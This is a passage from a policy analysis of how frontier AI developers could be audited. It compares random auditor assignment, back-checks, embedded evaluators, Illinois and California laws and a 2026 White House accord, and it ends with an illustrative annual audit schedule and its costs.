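In Gujarat, combining random assignment, central payment and back-checks cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, so this design has the strongest experimental support of the six. For AI developers, an independent body could keep a list of qualified audit firms, choose one at random for each developer and pay the firm from a fund to which all developers contribute. Illinois already makes large developers pay a share of its emergency management agency's costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so a levy would have some precedent there. But the legislature would have to change the rule that each developer hires its own auditor.

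A second team could repeat part of the work, such as rerunning a capability test on a stored copy of the model or recalculating the compute from the invoices. A judgement about whether senior safety staff have enough authority would be much harder to repeat. Back-checks would therefore make auditors more careful about facts than about judgements, and auditors might shift more of their criticism to the judgements because nobody would repeat them.

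Assigning each audit firm to a developer for three years instead of one would spread the cost of learning the developer's systems. The firm might grow too friendly with the developer over that time, but it could not extend the contract by being lenient.

Staff can correct both the company and the auditor if they can speak safely. In Illinois, a large developer must give monthly updates to staff who report concerns anonymously and tell its directors about the reports every quarter, leaving out any director a report implicates. But the law's protection against retaliation covers only staff who handle the risk of safety incidents, so it may not extend to an engineer who notices a false compute figure. California's new law protects the auditor's employees, so a junior auditor whose boss softens a finding can go to the Attorney General.

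### Illinois, the accord, embedded evaluators and California

Several audit arrangements for AI developers emerged in 2026, and in most of them the developer still selects the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the developer can foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | One audit a year, in a month it helps to choose |
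| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it gives up the choice | No law specifies | Who is present and what they may see |
| White House accord | The developer | Probably the developer | Almost everything, since it sets the date and method |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The client | The client | Whether there will be an audit at all |

In Illinois, the auditor need not check whether a developer reported incidents to the state on time. According to the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal use and false statements. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15. The auditor may still check whether the developer follows its own plan for handling incidents.

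Officials would also find it hard to repeat the auditor's work. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the auditor must describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. If the developer doesn't redact that passage, a reader may be able to tell whether the auditor sampled the whole year or only recent weeks.

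Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. If evaluators are always there, the company has no audit date to prepare for, and any extra care that staff take in their presence lasts all year.

A company can still control which teams and systems resident evaluators see, and Burnat and Davidson's second model suggests that it would then put its effort into whatever they can observe well. Evaluators who work alongside the engineers for years may also come to adopt their views. Rotating evaluators and bringing in outsiders for occasional checks would help. A stronger safeguard would be to give evaluators a written right to choose what they examine and to publish a warning when the company refuses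 access.

The White House accord of 29 September commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

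The accord's board committee will receive the outside auditor's reports, and it could become the accord's most useful part if it also hired the auditor. The managers whose work is under review would then have less influence over the audit, though the company would still pay for it. Listed American companies have had to let an independent board committee hire and oversee their financial auditor since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

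California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but doesn't require audits. According to the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law must register from 1 January 2029. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years and can't assess their own work. They must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If a company withholds records, the auditor must therefore report it, but the company faces no penalty, and the auditor only has to give the report to the company.

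An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit, so the hope of a later job can still influence them.

California passed a companion law, SB 813, under which the state will recognise expert "independent verification organisations". The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation, and the assessed company may pay it at market rates. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, which gives careful developers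 a reason to commission one. DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire licensed organisations of this kind, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### Secrets, scarce auditors and the case for notice

Auditors reach firmer conclusions if they can read code, logs and test results, but each additional reader increases the risk that secrets will leak. Gomez and colleagues list several ways to limit this risk. A company can let fewer people see the more sensitive material, have auditors work in a secure room and take nothing out, or limit how long and how fast they can read.

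Illinois and California may conflict on audit records. An Illinois developer can forbid its auditor to take notes or keep copies, while a registered auditor in California must keep the documents that support the results. From 2029, an audit firm that checks compliance with both states' laws in one visit might have to satisfy both rules. It could leave the documents under its own seal on the developer's premises, or with a custodian that neither the firm nor the developer controls. A back-check would need a similar arrangement anyway, because the second team can't review the first team's work without records of it.

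The shortage of auditors favours announced audits. Suppose a single qualified team spends eight weeks on each of six developers. The audits take 48 weeks, so they fit into a year only if they are scheduled almost back to back. Random dates would overlap, and the state would need a second team that would be idle for part of the year. A registry of existing auditors doesn't train new ones. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as it then stood, calling it premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards.

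Advance notice also improves the evidence. A developer that knows the date can retrieve old model versions, book computing time for tests and free the engineers who understand the logs. Auditors can bring a specialist in biology or computer security who isn't available at a day's notice. An auditor who arrives unannounced may spend two days finding out which database holds the results. It is therefore probably best to use a long announced audit for complicated questions about the past, and short random visits to check whatever an engineer can change in an afternoon.

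### One developer's year

The following schedule combines the six designs for a developer that trains and releases one large model during the year. The numbers are illustrative. An independent body has chosen the auditor at random for a three-year term, and the developer sends hashes of its filter settings, test results and training logs to a custodian every day.

| When | Check | Auditor's work (person-days) |
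|---|---|---|
| March, announced in January | Four-week audit of the past twelve months, with 20 past days drawn at random | 100 |
| Any month, with a 1 in 6 chance each time | Two-day visit to compare safeguards with that day's records | 8 on average |
| June, after the training run | Comparison of the compute figure with invoices and meter readings | 10 |
| September, before release | Twenty working days of tests on the new model | 60 |
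| October, after an incident | Check limited to the incident, because the developer reported it promptly | 12 |
| November | A second firm repeats part of the tests and calculations | 10 |

The total is 200 person-days, which would cost $500,000 at $2,500 a day. That is 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. Computing power for the tests and the time of the developer's own staff would add to the cost. About 11% of years would pass without a random visit, but the developer could never be sure in advance that a given year would be one of them.

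The developer at the start of the first section tightened its filter in January and loosened it in May. It could still do this under this schedule, but its records would show a loose filter for more than half the year, and 20 randomly drawn days would almost certainly include several when the filter was loose. If it recorded false settings instead, a visit in any month could expose them. If it undercounted the compute in a training run, auditors would compare its figure with a third party's invoices soon after the run ended.

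The schedule works less well for tests that the developer never promised and never ran. The auditor has no record of these tests to sample, and the developer can't be penalised for omitting them unless the law or an outside standard requires every developer to run them. The release audit helps a little because the auditor can run missing tests, but with three people and twenty working days, the auditor has to choose which ones to run.

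Illinois law already permits most of this schedule. A developer could ask an outside body to pick its auditor at random, agree to random visits in the contract and keep the necessary records. It would need a reason to volunteer for a stricter audit than its competitors face, such as a large customer or an insurer that requires the audit.
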